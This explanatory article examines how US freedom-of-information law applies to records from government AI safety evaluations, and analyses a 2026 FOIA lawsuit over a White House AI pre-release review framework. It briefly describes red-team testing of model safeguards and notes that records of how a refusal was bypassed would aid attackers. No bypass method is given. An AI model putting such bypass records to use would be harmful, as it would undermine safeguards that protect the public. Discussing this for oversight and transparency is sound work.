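# Freedom of Information Law and Government AI Safety Evaluations

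## What freedom-of-information laws require and what records AI testing creates

Freedom-of-information laws give people a right to see records that public bodies hold, subject to listed exceptions. The main US law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. Britain has the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (the UK Act), and the European Union has its own rules on access to documents. In recent years these governments have begun to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. They often test a model before its developer releases it.

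Suppose that a US agency tests a new model, finds that it can write working attacks on common software, and records this in a report. If a citizen then asks for a copy, the agency can refuse only on a ground in the statute, not merely because the report is sensitive or would embarrass the developer. It must also consider whether that ground covers the whole report or only some pages. The citizen may receive the full text, a redacted version, or a letter that declines to say whether any report exists.

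### How a FOIA request works

Before FOIA, US agencies could withhold official records for "good cause found", and no statute let people challenge a refusal in court. Congress replaced that arrangement with FOIA. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service (Barczewski, 2024), describes the law as a three-part system. Agencies must publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. They must post certain other material online without waiting for a request. They must release everything else on request, unless an exemption applies.

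Anyone may request records under FOIA, including companies, foreigners and foreign governments, and the requester generally need not give a reason. Intelligence agencies are a partial exception, since they may not release records to foreign governments. If FOIA compels release to one requester, it compels release to all of them, so an agency that must give a university laboratory a report on a model's weaknesses must also give it to a criminal who asks. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, also requires an agency to post a released record online once people have requested it three times.

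FOIA applies to the executive branch, including departments, the armed forces, government corporations and independent regulators. It does not apply to Congress, the courts, the states or private companies, so nobody can use it to make an AI developer hand over tests that the developer ran for itself and did not share. Within the Executive Office of the President, FOIA covers units with substantial authority of their own, such as the Office of Management and Budget, but not units whose sole function is to advise and assist the president, such as the National Security Council.

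The document must also be an agency record. Under a Supreme Court test that Barczewski sets out, this means that the agency created or obtained the document and controls it when the request arrives. A developer's internal safety report can therefore become an agency record once the developer hands it over. To judge control, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, looks at four things:

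- whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely
- how far agency staff have read or relied on it
- how far it has become part of the agency's files

An agency's unused right to obtain a document does not make the document an agency record. This probably leaves a gap in FOIA's coverage of AI testing. If government staff run their tests on a developer's computers and the logs stay there, the logs may never become agency records, though a court might still find that the agency controlled them in practice. FOIA also does not require an agency to write anything new, so if the agency never compared two models, a requester cannot use FOIA to make it do so.

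Once a valid request reaches the right office, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It can take 10 more in "unusual circumstances", such as the need to consult another agency with a substantial interest in the records. The agency must indicate in its decision which documents it will release and which exemptions it will claim, but it may release the documents later. McCraw and Townsend (2023), lawyers at the New York Times and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, warn in their practitioners' outline *Hot Topics in Federal FOIA* that agencies rarely meet these deadlines and that a wait of months for a basic answer is not unusual.

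A requester can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request forward in the queue. The two main ways to qualify are to show that delay could reasonably be expected to pose an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or, for a person whose main work is spreading information, typically a journalist, to show an urgent need to inform the public about federal government activity. The requester must certify that the reasons given are true, and the agency must decide within 10 days whether to expedite the request. According to McCraw and Townsend, agencies rarely grant expedited processing.

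If the agency refuses all or part of the request, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who then has another 20 working days to decide. The requester can normally sue only after that. But if the agency misses its first deadline, the requester can sue in federal district court without appealing first, as long as the suit is filed before the agency answers.

In court, the judge decides the matter afresh, without deferring to the agency's conclusion, and the agency bears the burden of justifying what it withheld. This is much more favourable to the requester than most litigation against the government. However, Barczewski notes that courts give the executive some deference where national security is at stake, a qualification that bears directly on AI testing.

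The requester also has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. To reduce this disadvantage, agencies usually file a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index describes each withheld record, names the exemption and explains why it applies to a particular part of the record. Officials may give the same reasons in sworn statements. Judges can also read the records in private, but they generally do so only in exceptional cases.

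Companies can also sue to stop a release. When an agency thinks it may have to disclose confidential commercial information, an executive order generally requires it to notify the company that supplied the information and hear its objections. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can file a "reverse-FOIA" suit. The company then bears the burden of proof, and the court reviews the agency's decision more leniently than in a requester's suit. A developer that shares a model with government testers can therefore usually object before the agency releases its information, but it can't veto the release.

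### The exemptions and their limits

Congress wrote nine exemptions into FOIA, and courts treat the list as exclusive. Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 matter most for AI testing.

| Exemption | What it covers | Bearing on AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information on national defense or foreign policy | **Major:** findings about weapons or cyberattacks, if classified |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | Slight |
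| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | **Major:** depends on whether Congress has passed such a statute |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government | **Major:** what developers tell the testers |
| 5 | Internal government memoranda and letters that a legal privilege protects | **Major:** drafts, advice and recommendations |
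| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly invade privacy | Slight: personal details of staff |
| 7 | Law-enforcement records, where release would cause one of six listed harms | Occasional |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of financial institutions | Slight |
| 9 | Geological data about wells | None |

No exemption covers information simply because it is dangerous. The closest, a clause of Exemption 7 on risks to a person's life or physical safety, applies only to records compiled for law enforcement. An agency that wants to withhold instructions for misuse has to use another exemption.

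Exemption 1 covers national security records only if an official has classified them under the rules in the governing executive order. Those rules let an agency classify a document after someone requests it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official involved. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute exempts from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set out particular criteria for withholding or types of information to withhold. A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by name, so a new law meant to keep AI test results secret by this route would need that citation.

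Exemption 4 depends largely on whether the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, the deliberative process, meaning the advice and drafts that come before a decision. That protection ends when a record is 25 years old, so it can cover records about this year's models for decades.

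Two general rules narrow the exemptions. The first is segregability, the duty to release whatever parts of a record are not exempt. If a 60-page report contains four pages of attack instructions, the agency can delete those pages but must release the rest if it can reasonably separate them. It must normally mark how much it has deleted and under which exemption. It also may not cut a passage simply because the requester did not ask about it.

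The second is the foreseeable-harm rule. It began as a policy in 1993, when Attorney General Janet Reno announced that the Department of Justice would defend an agency's use of an exemption in court only where the agency reasonably foresaw harm to the interest behind it. Congress added a similar rule to FOIA in 2016. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. McCraw and Townsend recount that in a 2021 case about internal deliberations, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must explain concretely how disclosure "would", not merely "could", do damage, and that fear of embarrassment is not enough.

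Under the U.S. Code, the rule does not require agencies to disclose anything that falls under Exemption 3 or that another law forbids them to release. This exception may also cover part of Exemption 4, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain confidential business information without legal authority. The rule therefore has the most force against Exemption 5, where agencies have the most discretion, and may have much less against claims that disclosure would reveal a developer's secrets.

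An agency sometimes refuses to say whether a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When reporters and others asked for records about the ship, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny any government involvement. An agency that gives a Glomar response must show that one of the nine exemptions covers even the fact of a record's existence. An agency could make this argument about AI testing, because admitting that a report exists could reveal that a company has an unannounced model or that an intelligence agency is interested in it. The argument would be much weaker if the government had already announced the model's testing.

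The UK Act and the EU rules also combine a general right of access with exceptions. Some of those exceptions are subject to a public interest test, in which the public body must weigh the interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. FOIA has no general test of this kind, so a US requester cannot obtain a classified safety finding solely by arguing that the public badly needs to see it.

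### What an evaluation is and who runs it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. Testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them, and grade the answers against a key or with the help of experts. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. Some studies instead measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. In November 2026 the US government asked for public comment on draft guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Governments are mostly interested in frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability at the time.

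In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change matched a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Agreements and evaluations from the first half of 2026 use the name CAISI.

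NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers among CAISI's tasks, along with "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "unclassified" suggests that much of the center's work starts outside FOIA's Exemption 1, so officials who want to keep it secret must classify it later or rely on another legal ground.

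The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. NIST said at the time that the institute, in collaboration with its British counterpart, would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

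The center also coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, so several agencies may hold copies of the same report, and each answers FOIA requests for its own records. The White House is also involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to co-manage the center.

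A move like that could matter to a requester, because an agency does not "withhold" a record that left its possession before the request arrived. The requester may still be able to get the record, but would have to know which office to ask. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit treated the science office as an agency subject to FOIA, and held that work records do not fall outside the statute just because the office's head keeps them in a private email account. A separate 2026 suit concerns the White House's own rules for testing AI models.

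Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also tests frontier models, and NIST lists a joint exercise by AISI and CAISI among its announcements. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate models as part of enforcing the EU's AI Act.

### The records that testing leaves behind

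A single evaluation can produce thousands of pages of records. These differ greatly in what their release would reveal, so it is useful to distinguish eight kinds.

1. Test questions and tools. These are the tasks, the answer keys and the software that runs and grades the test. Some would be hazardous to publish, since a good question about making a nerve agent may contain part of the answer. Others would merely become useless, because developers could train models on them. Practice varies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported the publication of DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI produced to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. By contrast, a NIST testing platform grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported. No FOIA exemption mentions the integrity of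 a test.

2. Transcripts of model answers. A transcript records what testers typed and what the model produced, including any code it wrote or commands it ran. It is the best evidence of whether the testers graded fairly. It is also where working attack code or laboratory instructions would appear if the model supplied them.

3. Scores. A score might be the share of tasks that a model completed, or its result next to that of human experts. A bare number teaches an attacker little beyond which model to choose. It can matter commercially, especially before a product launch, so a developer may object to its release even when security officials do not.

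4. Descriptions of weaknesses. These explain how a safeguard failed, for instance which form of words got past a refusal. Of the eight kinds this is probably the most useful to a person with bad intentions, at least until the developer fixes the fault. Afterwards the danger may fall, unless the same trick works on other models.

5. Thresholds. A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a government or developer has said that it will do something, such as restrict access or delay a release. Without it, an outsider who sees a score cannot tell whether it should have caused alarm. The general wording of a threshold seldom reveals a method of attack, though a very detailed one might show developers how to stay just beneath it.

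6. Agreements with developers. These set out what access the testers get, what they may publish and what they have promised to keep confidential. Reading one is the most direct way to learn whether a company can delay or edit the government's findings. Developers may claim Exemption 4 for the terms, but an agreement also records the government's own commitments, which are hard to describe as a company's trade secret.

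7. Procedures. These cover how an agency chooses models, who sees the results and who decides what to do about them. Some may belong online without any request, because agencies must post policy statements they have adopted and staff instructions that affect a member of the public. An agency might reply that a voluntary program affects nobody's rights, or that its procedures are still drafts under Exemption 5.

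8. Correspondence. Emails and letters show whether testers raised a concern, how the developer answered and whether anyone softened a conclusion. Messages between officials often fall under Exemption 5 if they are part of making a decision. Messages to a developer fit that exemption less easily, since its text speaks of letters between or within agencies, although Exemption 4 may protect the company's side of the exchange.

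One document can contain several of these. A final report, for example, may open with scores, discuss a threshold and attach transcripts as an appendix. Under the duty to segregate, the agency cannot withhold the first page because of the appendix. Separation will sometimes be difficult, because a sentence explaining why a score is alarming may itself describe the weakness.

### Release on request and publication by choice

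Some evaluation results are public even though no FOIA request compelled their release. NIST announced findings from CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its website also has the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out that June. Both models are Chinese and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI presumably had less confidential company information to protect than when it tests an unreleased American model. The agency seems to have published these results voluntarily. FOIA's posting rules cover final opinions and orders in agency cases, policy statements, certain staff manuals and records that are requested repeatedly. They do not obviously cover a test result that nobody has requested.

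An agency cannot refuse a request just because it would rather not publish the records. If CAISI stopped publishing evaluations, it would still have to search for the reports when somebody asked, release what was not exempt and, if challenged, defend withholding the rest in court. The exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so officials can release an internal draft that Exemption 5 would cover. They cannot release information that the Trade Secrets Act or another statute forbids them to disclose.

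Publication can also weaken a later claim of secrecy, because an agency generally cannot use an exemption to withhold information it has officially acknowledged. But according to McCraw and Townsend, courts typically require release of only the exact information acknowledged, so publishing a model's score does not by itself require an agency to release the transcripts behind it.

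## The lawsuit over the White House's rules for testing AI models

In August 2026 the White House finished its rules for reviewing advanced AI models before release but declined to publish them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the rules under FOIA and sued a few weeks later. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, is in the federal district court in Washington. The government has withheld all of the text, though one might expect it to have released at least part, since procedures are among the least dangerous records that AI testing produces.

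### The order and the framework

The rules come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model" (Section 3(a)), and a voluntary framework with AI developers (Section 3(b)). Under the framework, as described in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a developer would ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before providing the model to anyone else. The framework would also allow for the selection of "trusted partners", organisations that can use a model before the public can. According to the complaint, the order requires secrecy for the benchmarks but does not designate the framework as classified.

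On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials met leading technology companies at the White House the next day, and some details later reached the press, including the exemption of open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

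Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the brief that accompanied the lawsuit, collects press reports on the framework. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, meaning their developers do not release the underlying files, and that have advanced abilities that could threaten national security. It apparently does not define either condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review work.

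How voluntary this is in practice is debatable. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls to make the developer Anthropic suspend two models worldwide, and gave it ninety minutes to comply. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The disagreement matters for Exemption 5 because courts are less willing to let agencies withhold rules than advice.

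### The requests and the suit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and BIS. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked first for the complete text of the framework, then for records showing which companies were taking part and the framework's legal authority. It also asked for the same kinds of records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which the government and AI companies find and fix software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for covering a model.

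Protect Democracy requested expedited processing as an organisation whose main work is informing the public. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". For the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported that it had received 13 requests, processed 110 and had a backlog of 144. Five months before its reply, it had proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), which affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" of records. Protect Democracy treated the August reply as a refusal to expedite and appealed. BIS and the Treasury did not answer within the ten days that FOIA allows for a decision on expediting. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

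Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1. The ordinary deadline of 20 working days had not run out, so the suit rested mainly on the failure to expedite. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect while a case is pending. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records or justify withholding them by September 30.

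A judge deciding on such an injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the order would hurt others, and whether it would serve the public interest. Injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, but courts have granted them when records would otherwise arrive too late to inform a public debate. Protect Democracy won such a ruling in 2017, in a case about the government's legal reasons for using force in Syria. This time it cited a vote in Congress on the cyber-information statute behind GOLD EAGLE, bills before the California legislature, and the pace of AI development. It argued that if developers release new models every few weeks, each release is another use of rules that outsiders cannot check.

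Six people gave sworn declarations in support. Deana El-Mallawany, counsel at Protect Democracy, said on the group's behalf that it would publish and analyse the records (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026). *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the secrecy kept reporters from checking officials' statements against the text or telling readers which companies were in the scheme. Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, said his site had covered classified programs before, but never an unclassified regulatory system that gave a few private parties special access to its details. He wanted to investigate whether the framework had favoured government insiders, though he did not claim that it had, and said journalists had no way of finding out.

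Becker (2026), in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, complained that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". California was considering a bill on AI standards that could overlap with the federal rules, and federal officials had reportedly taken the position that federal policy might override state laws.

The business declarations were mostly about planning. Tom Chavez, a founder and investor, argued in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) that secret rules favour established companies, because a start-up has no government-relations department and no seat at a private meeting. Griff Bohm, whose firm invests in companies that check AI systems for safety and compliance, supports government review before release. He objected that investors can price a known rule, even a burdensome one, but not an unknown one, and that companies had to build testing products to a specification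 they had not read. Arthur Rothrock said in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) that he had lost access to two Anthropic models in the June suspension. His legal software company had received no notice or explanation, and he could not tell whether his competitors were among the roughly one hundred organisations that reportedly had early access.

Other critics made similar points outside the courtroom. In an article that Hendrix attached to his declaration, Merve Hickok wrote that participating companies would presumably learn how their own models scored while the public would learn nothing. In another attached article, Michelle De Mooy warned that a process built on White House discretion might become permanent before anyone else had a say in it. Jake Taylor, who had set up the Commerce Department's AI testing center, argued that the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards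 outweighed any risk from disclosing them.

These statements are good evidence of urgency, which was the issue on September 1, but much weaker evidence on whether the government may withhold the records, because FOIA has no general public interest test. A judge could believe everything Becker and the investors said and still find that the framework is classified.

### What the government released and what it withheld

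The Office of Science and Technology Policy released the first records, 132 heavily redacted pages, within two weeks. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who was astonished by the speed. Marcus subtitled his post, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), "Very partly". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that the White House had still not released the framework itself.

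In a joint report to the court on September 15, the request shrank to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE

Narrowing a request gives the agency less to search and gets the requester an answer sooner about the records that matter most. Narrowing the request does not normally oblige the agency to release what it finds.

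ONCD responded on behalf of all four defendants on October 30 with a letter and Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every one in full. The government said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

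| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index describes none of the 30 documents as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either no such document exists, the companies joined on terms that nobody wrote down in one place, or the search missed it. Protect Democracy can challenge the adequacy of the search. On legal authority, the government cited only the draft order. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

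### Is the framework properly classified?

Exemption 1 applies only if officials followed the procedures in the governing executive order and the information meets that order's criteria. President Obama signed the current order, Executive Order 13526, in 2009. It was still in use in September 2025, when a federal judge ruled on records that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had withheld under it. The Justice Department summarises the case in *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

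Executive Order 13526 allows an official to classify information only on four conditions:

- the official has "original classification authority", a power that the president or a delegate confers
- the government owns, produced or controls the information
- the information falls into one of eight listed categories
- the official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage

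Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The categories most likely to cover the framework are scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security.

The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". In the October letter, the government said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage", which is more than the Secret standard but lacks the word "exceptionally" from the Top Secret standard. A judge would probably treat this as loose drafting, since Exemption 1 covers properly classified information at any level. A classified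 document must be marked with its level, who classified it and why, so the government should be able to clear up the matter easily if officials followed the rules.

The dates are more awkward for the government. The framework is dated July 31. The official's remark about unclassified "things" was on August 3, the meeting with companies was on August 4, and Protect Democracy filed its FOIA request on August 7. If the remark was accurate and referred to the framework, someone classified the framework later, quite possibly after the request.

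That would not be illegal in itself, but the government would have to show that the agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official in charge of its classified information personally took part in the decision or directed it. The government could also say that the official quoted anonymously was speaking loosely or was mistaken, and that the framework had been classified all along. A sworn declaration from the person who classified it would carry more weight with a judge than an anonymous quotation.

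The remark also does not count as an official disclosure of the framework's contents. Under the D.C. Circuit's test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the information already released must be as specific as the information requested, match it, and have become public through an official and documented disclosure. An unnamed official's description of a document's status does not disclose its contents. Leaks to reporters about 30-day reviews and access logs also fail the test because they lack an official source. The published text of the order does have an official source, because the president signed it. If the framework only repeats section 3(b), it is hard to see how releasing those sentences could harm anyone.

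The August 4 meeting may be Protect Democracy's best evidence. Executive Order 13526 lets people see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for a lawful government purpose. If officials handed the seven pages to company executives who had no clearance, either the document was not classified on August 4 or somebody broke the rules. A breach of the rules would not help the plaintiff much, since an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. It would help a great deal if the document was not classified that day, because that would confirm the official's remark and leave the government to explain what changed.

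The government may be able to answer this by showing that everyone in the room had a clearance, or that officials described the framework aloud or showed a shorter version. Protect Democracy's brief says the White House "shared" the framework with key companies, but it relies on press reports. Of the two parties, only the government can establish what the companies saw and under what conditions.

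Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A violation depends on the officials' purpose. Chavez's complaint that secrecy protects incumbents and Hendrix's worry about favouritism both concern competition, but showing that secrecy hurts start-ups does not show that officials classified the framework in order to hurt them. Courts generally presume that officials act in good faith unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Hendrix said explicitly that he had none. On present evidence I would not expect an argument based on this prohibition to succeed, so the plaintiff would do better to concentrate on the dates.

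The government could argue that releasing the framework would do damage because it explains how reviewers store an unreleased model, who can reach it, what they log and how long the review lasts. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal a model might learn when and where to try. The text might also reveal which abilities worry the government most and which ones it is not looking for. In national security cases, the D.C. Circuit asks only whether the agency's prediction of harm is logical or plausible, and that prediction is at least plausible for some of the seven pages.

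The government's argument for secrecy is less plausible when applied to all of the rules. The names of the offices in charge, the steps a developer takes to join, and the grounds for choosing trusted partners do not tell a thief much. Protect Democracy has said that it does not want the classified thresholds, so the government could black those out without dispute. The government's claim that no part of the rules can be separated and released looks like the weakest part of its position on Exemption 1, though the judge would have to see the text to be sure.

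### Can Exemption 5 cover a finished framework?

The government has invoked three privileges under Exemption 5: presidential communications, deliberative process and attorney-client.

The deliberative-process privilege covers material that is both predecisional, meaning officials wrote it before settling on a policy, and deliberative, meaning it was part of working out what the policy should be. The privilege is meant to let officials give frank advice and change their minds in private. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that whether a document is final depends on whether the agency treats it as its final view, and that a draft does not become final just because it was the last one written.

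The government listed the withheld version in response to a request for the completed text, so it is presumably the policy unless a later version exists. If one does, the government should have listed that instead. The government could still argue that the withheld version is a late draft, because it is dated July 31, the day before the deadline.

The "working law" doctrine makes it hard to withhold a document that contains the policy. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears wanted memoranda in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to file complaints against employers and unions. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to release memoranda that decided against filing, because they ended the matter and were therefore final decisions. Memoranda directing an office to file were exempt because the case was only beginning. The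 principle is that the public has a strong interest in the reasons and rules an agency actually acts on, but little interest in ideas it considered and dropped.

The government can argue that a voluntary framework isn't "law" in this sense, because no developer has to join, nobody can be fined for staying out, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Protect Democracy can reply that *Sears* is about an agency's effective law and policy, including policy that binds nobody outside the agency. The framework also affects people who never agreed to it. If officials use it to decide who may have a model weeks before everyone else, a company left off the list loses early access under rules it cannot read. The June suspension gives developers a further reason to take an invitation from the government seriously.

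I find the plaintiff's argument stronger here, at least for the passages on trusted partners. But courts have applied the doctrine mainly to documents that settle how an agency will treat particular people or cases, and a judge who took the word "voluntary" at face value could reasonably disagree.

Sharing the framework with companies creates a separate problem under Exemption 5. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Interior Department had exchanged documents with Indian tribes about how to divide scarce water. It argued that the tribes were like outside consultants, whose advice courts often treat as internal to an agency. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the tribes were pressing their own claims at the expense of others who wanted the same water. The documents were therefore not communications within or between agencies,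 and Exemption 5 did not apply.

AI developers have their own interests too, and compete with companies that were not at the meeting, so any comments they sent to the White House about the framework would be hard to fit within Exemption 5 after *Klamath*. The framework itself is a closer case, because officials wrote it and may have circulated it only inside the government before August 4. Protect Democracy would then argue that showing it to outsiders waived the privilege. That argument is good if the companies received the text, but poor if they only heard a summary.

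The government can avoid some of these difficulties by invoking the presidential-communications privilege, which protects communications with the president and those that the president's close advisers write or receive in preparing advice for the president. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that the privilege covers whole documents, including facts, and can cover final documents as well as drafts. An agency that establishes the privilege is therefore much less likely to have to disclose material under *Sears* or the duty to release separable passages.

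The same decision also limits the privilege in ways that help the plaintiff. Some White House officials both advise the president and run programs with authority of their own. When such an official claims the privilege, the government must prove that the communication was part of advising the president. The court added that the privilege should not shield government operations that do not require the president's personal decision. It also held that the White House had given up the privilege for the particular documents it chose to show outsiders. ONCD appears to both advise the president and exercise authority of its own. President Trump's order left the framework to federal agencies, and if they completed it without sending it back for his approval, it is unclear whom they were advising.

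The closest precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013). President Obama had signed a directive on global development policy. The government had sent it to many agencies and published a summary, but withheld the text, claiming the presidential-communications privilege. Judge Ellen Huvelle of the district court in Washington read the directive privately and ordered its release. She reasoned that the privilege exists to protect the advice and deliberation behind a president's decisions, and that a final, unclassified directive in wide circulation reveals little of either. She wrote that ruling otherwise would permit government by "secret law".

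The framework is arguably an easier case for disclosure, since it seems to have gone outside the government altogether. But Huvelle relied on the fact that the directive was not classified, and her decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. The ruling would therefore help Protect Democracy considerably only if the group first defeated the claim that the framework is classified.

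### The draft executive order

The government has a stronger case for withholding the other seven-page document, a draft order dated May 24, nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft was used to prepare a decision that only the president could make. According to the index, it includes discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law and reviews proposed executive orders.

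Any of the three privileges might cover it. A draft for the president's signature is close to the centre of the presidential-communications privilege if it went to or came from the president or close advisers. It is also predecisional, as the deliberative-process privilege requires. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer to obtain legal advice, and an agency can be the client. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to withhold an opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI. The office could say what the law allowed but could not decide what the FBI would do, so its opinion was not the FBI's working law.

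Protect Democracy has two replies. The first is that, under *Sears*, an agency that expressly adopts a memorandum as the basis for its policy can no longer treat it as private advice. Acting in line with the advice is not enough, however, and nothing public suggests that the president or ONCD adopted this discussion by name. The second is the foreseeable-harm rule, which requires the government to explain concretely how release would damage future deliberations. Some passages may be identical to the order that the president later published, and those could be released, though readers would learn nothing new from them. A judge is likely to let the government withhold the passages that changed and the lawyers' comments, because they would reveal a good deal about the deliberations.

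The government has identified only one record that explains what law the framework rests on, and that record is probably exempt from disclosure. If the search was adequate, there may be no other document to obtain. Congress could ask for an explanation, and a company with a legal grievance could try to force one by suing over the program itself.

### What a court could decide

The government can withhold a passage if even one exemption applies to it, so Protect Democracy must defeat every claimed exemption to obtain the framework's full text. The claims include Exemptions 1 and 5, and Exemption 3 based on the 2015 cyber-information statute. In a case like this, the government usually next files sworn declarations in support of its index, and both sides ask for judgment without a trial.

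The court could rule either way on three questions about the framework. The first is whether officials classified it properly, and when. The second is whether companies received the text itself, which affects both the classification claim and the privileges. The third is whether rules for a voluntary program can be working law. The first two depend on facts that a good declaration could settle quickly, and the government's willingness to supply one will help show how strong its position is. The framework is only seven pages long, so the judge could also read it in private and quickly see whether the whole text is as sensitive as the government claims.

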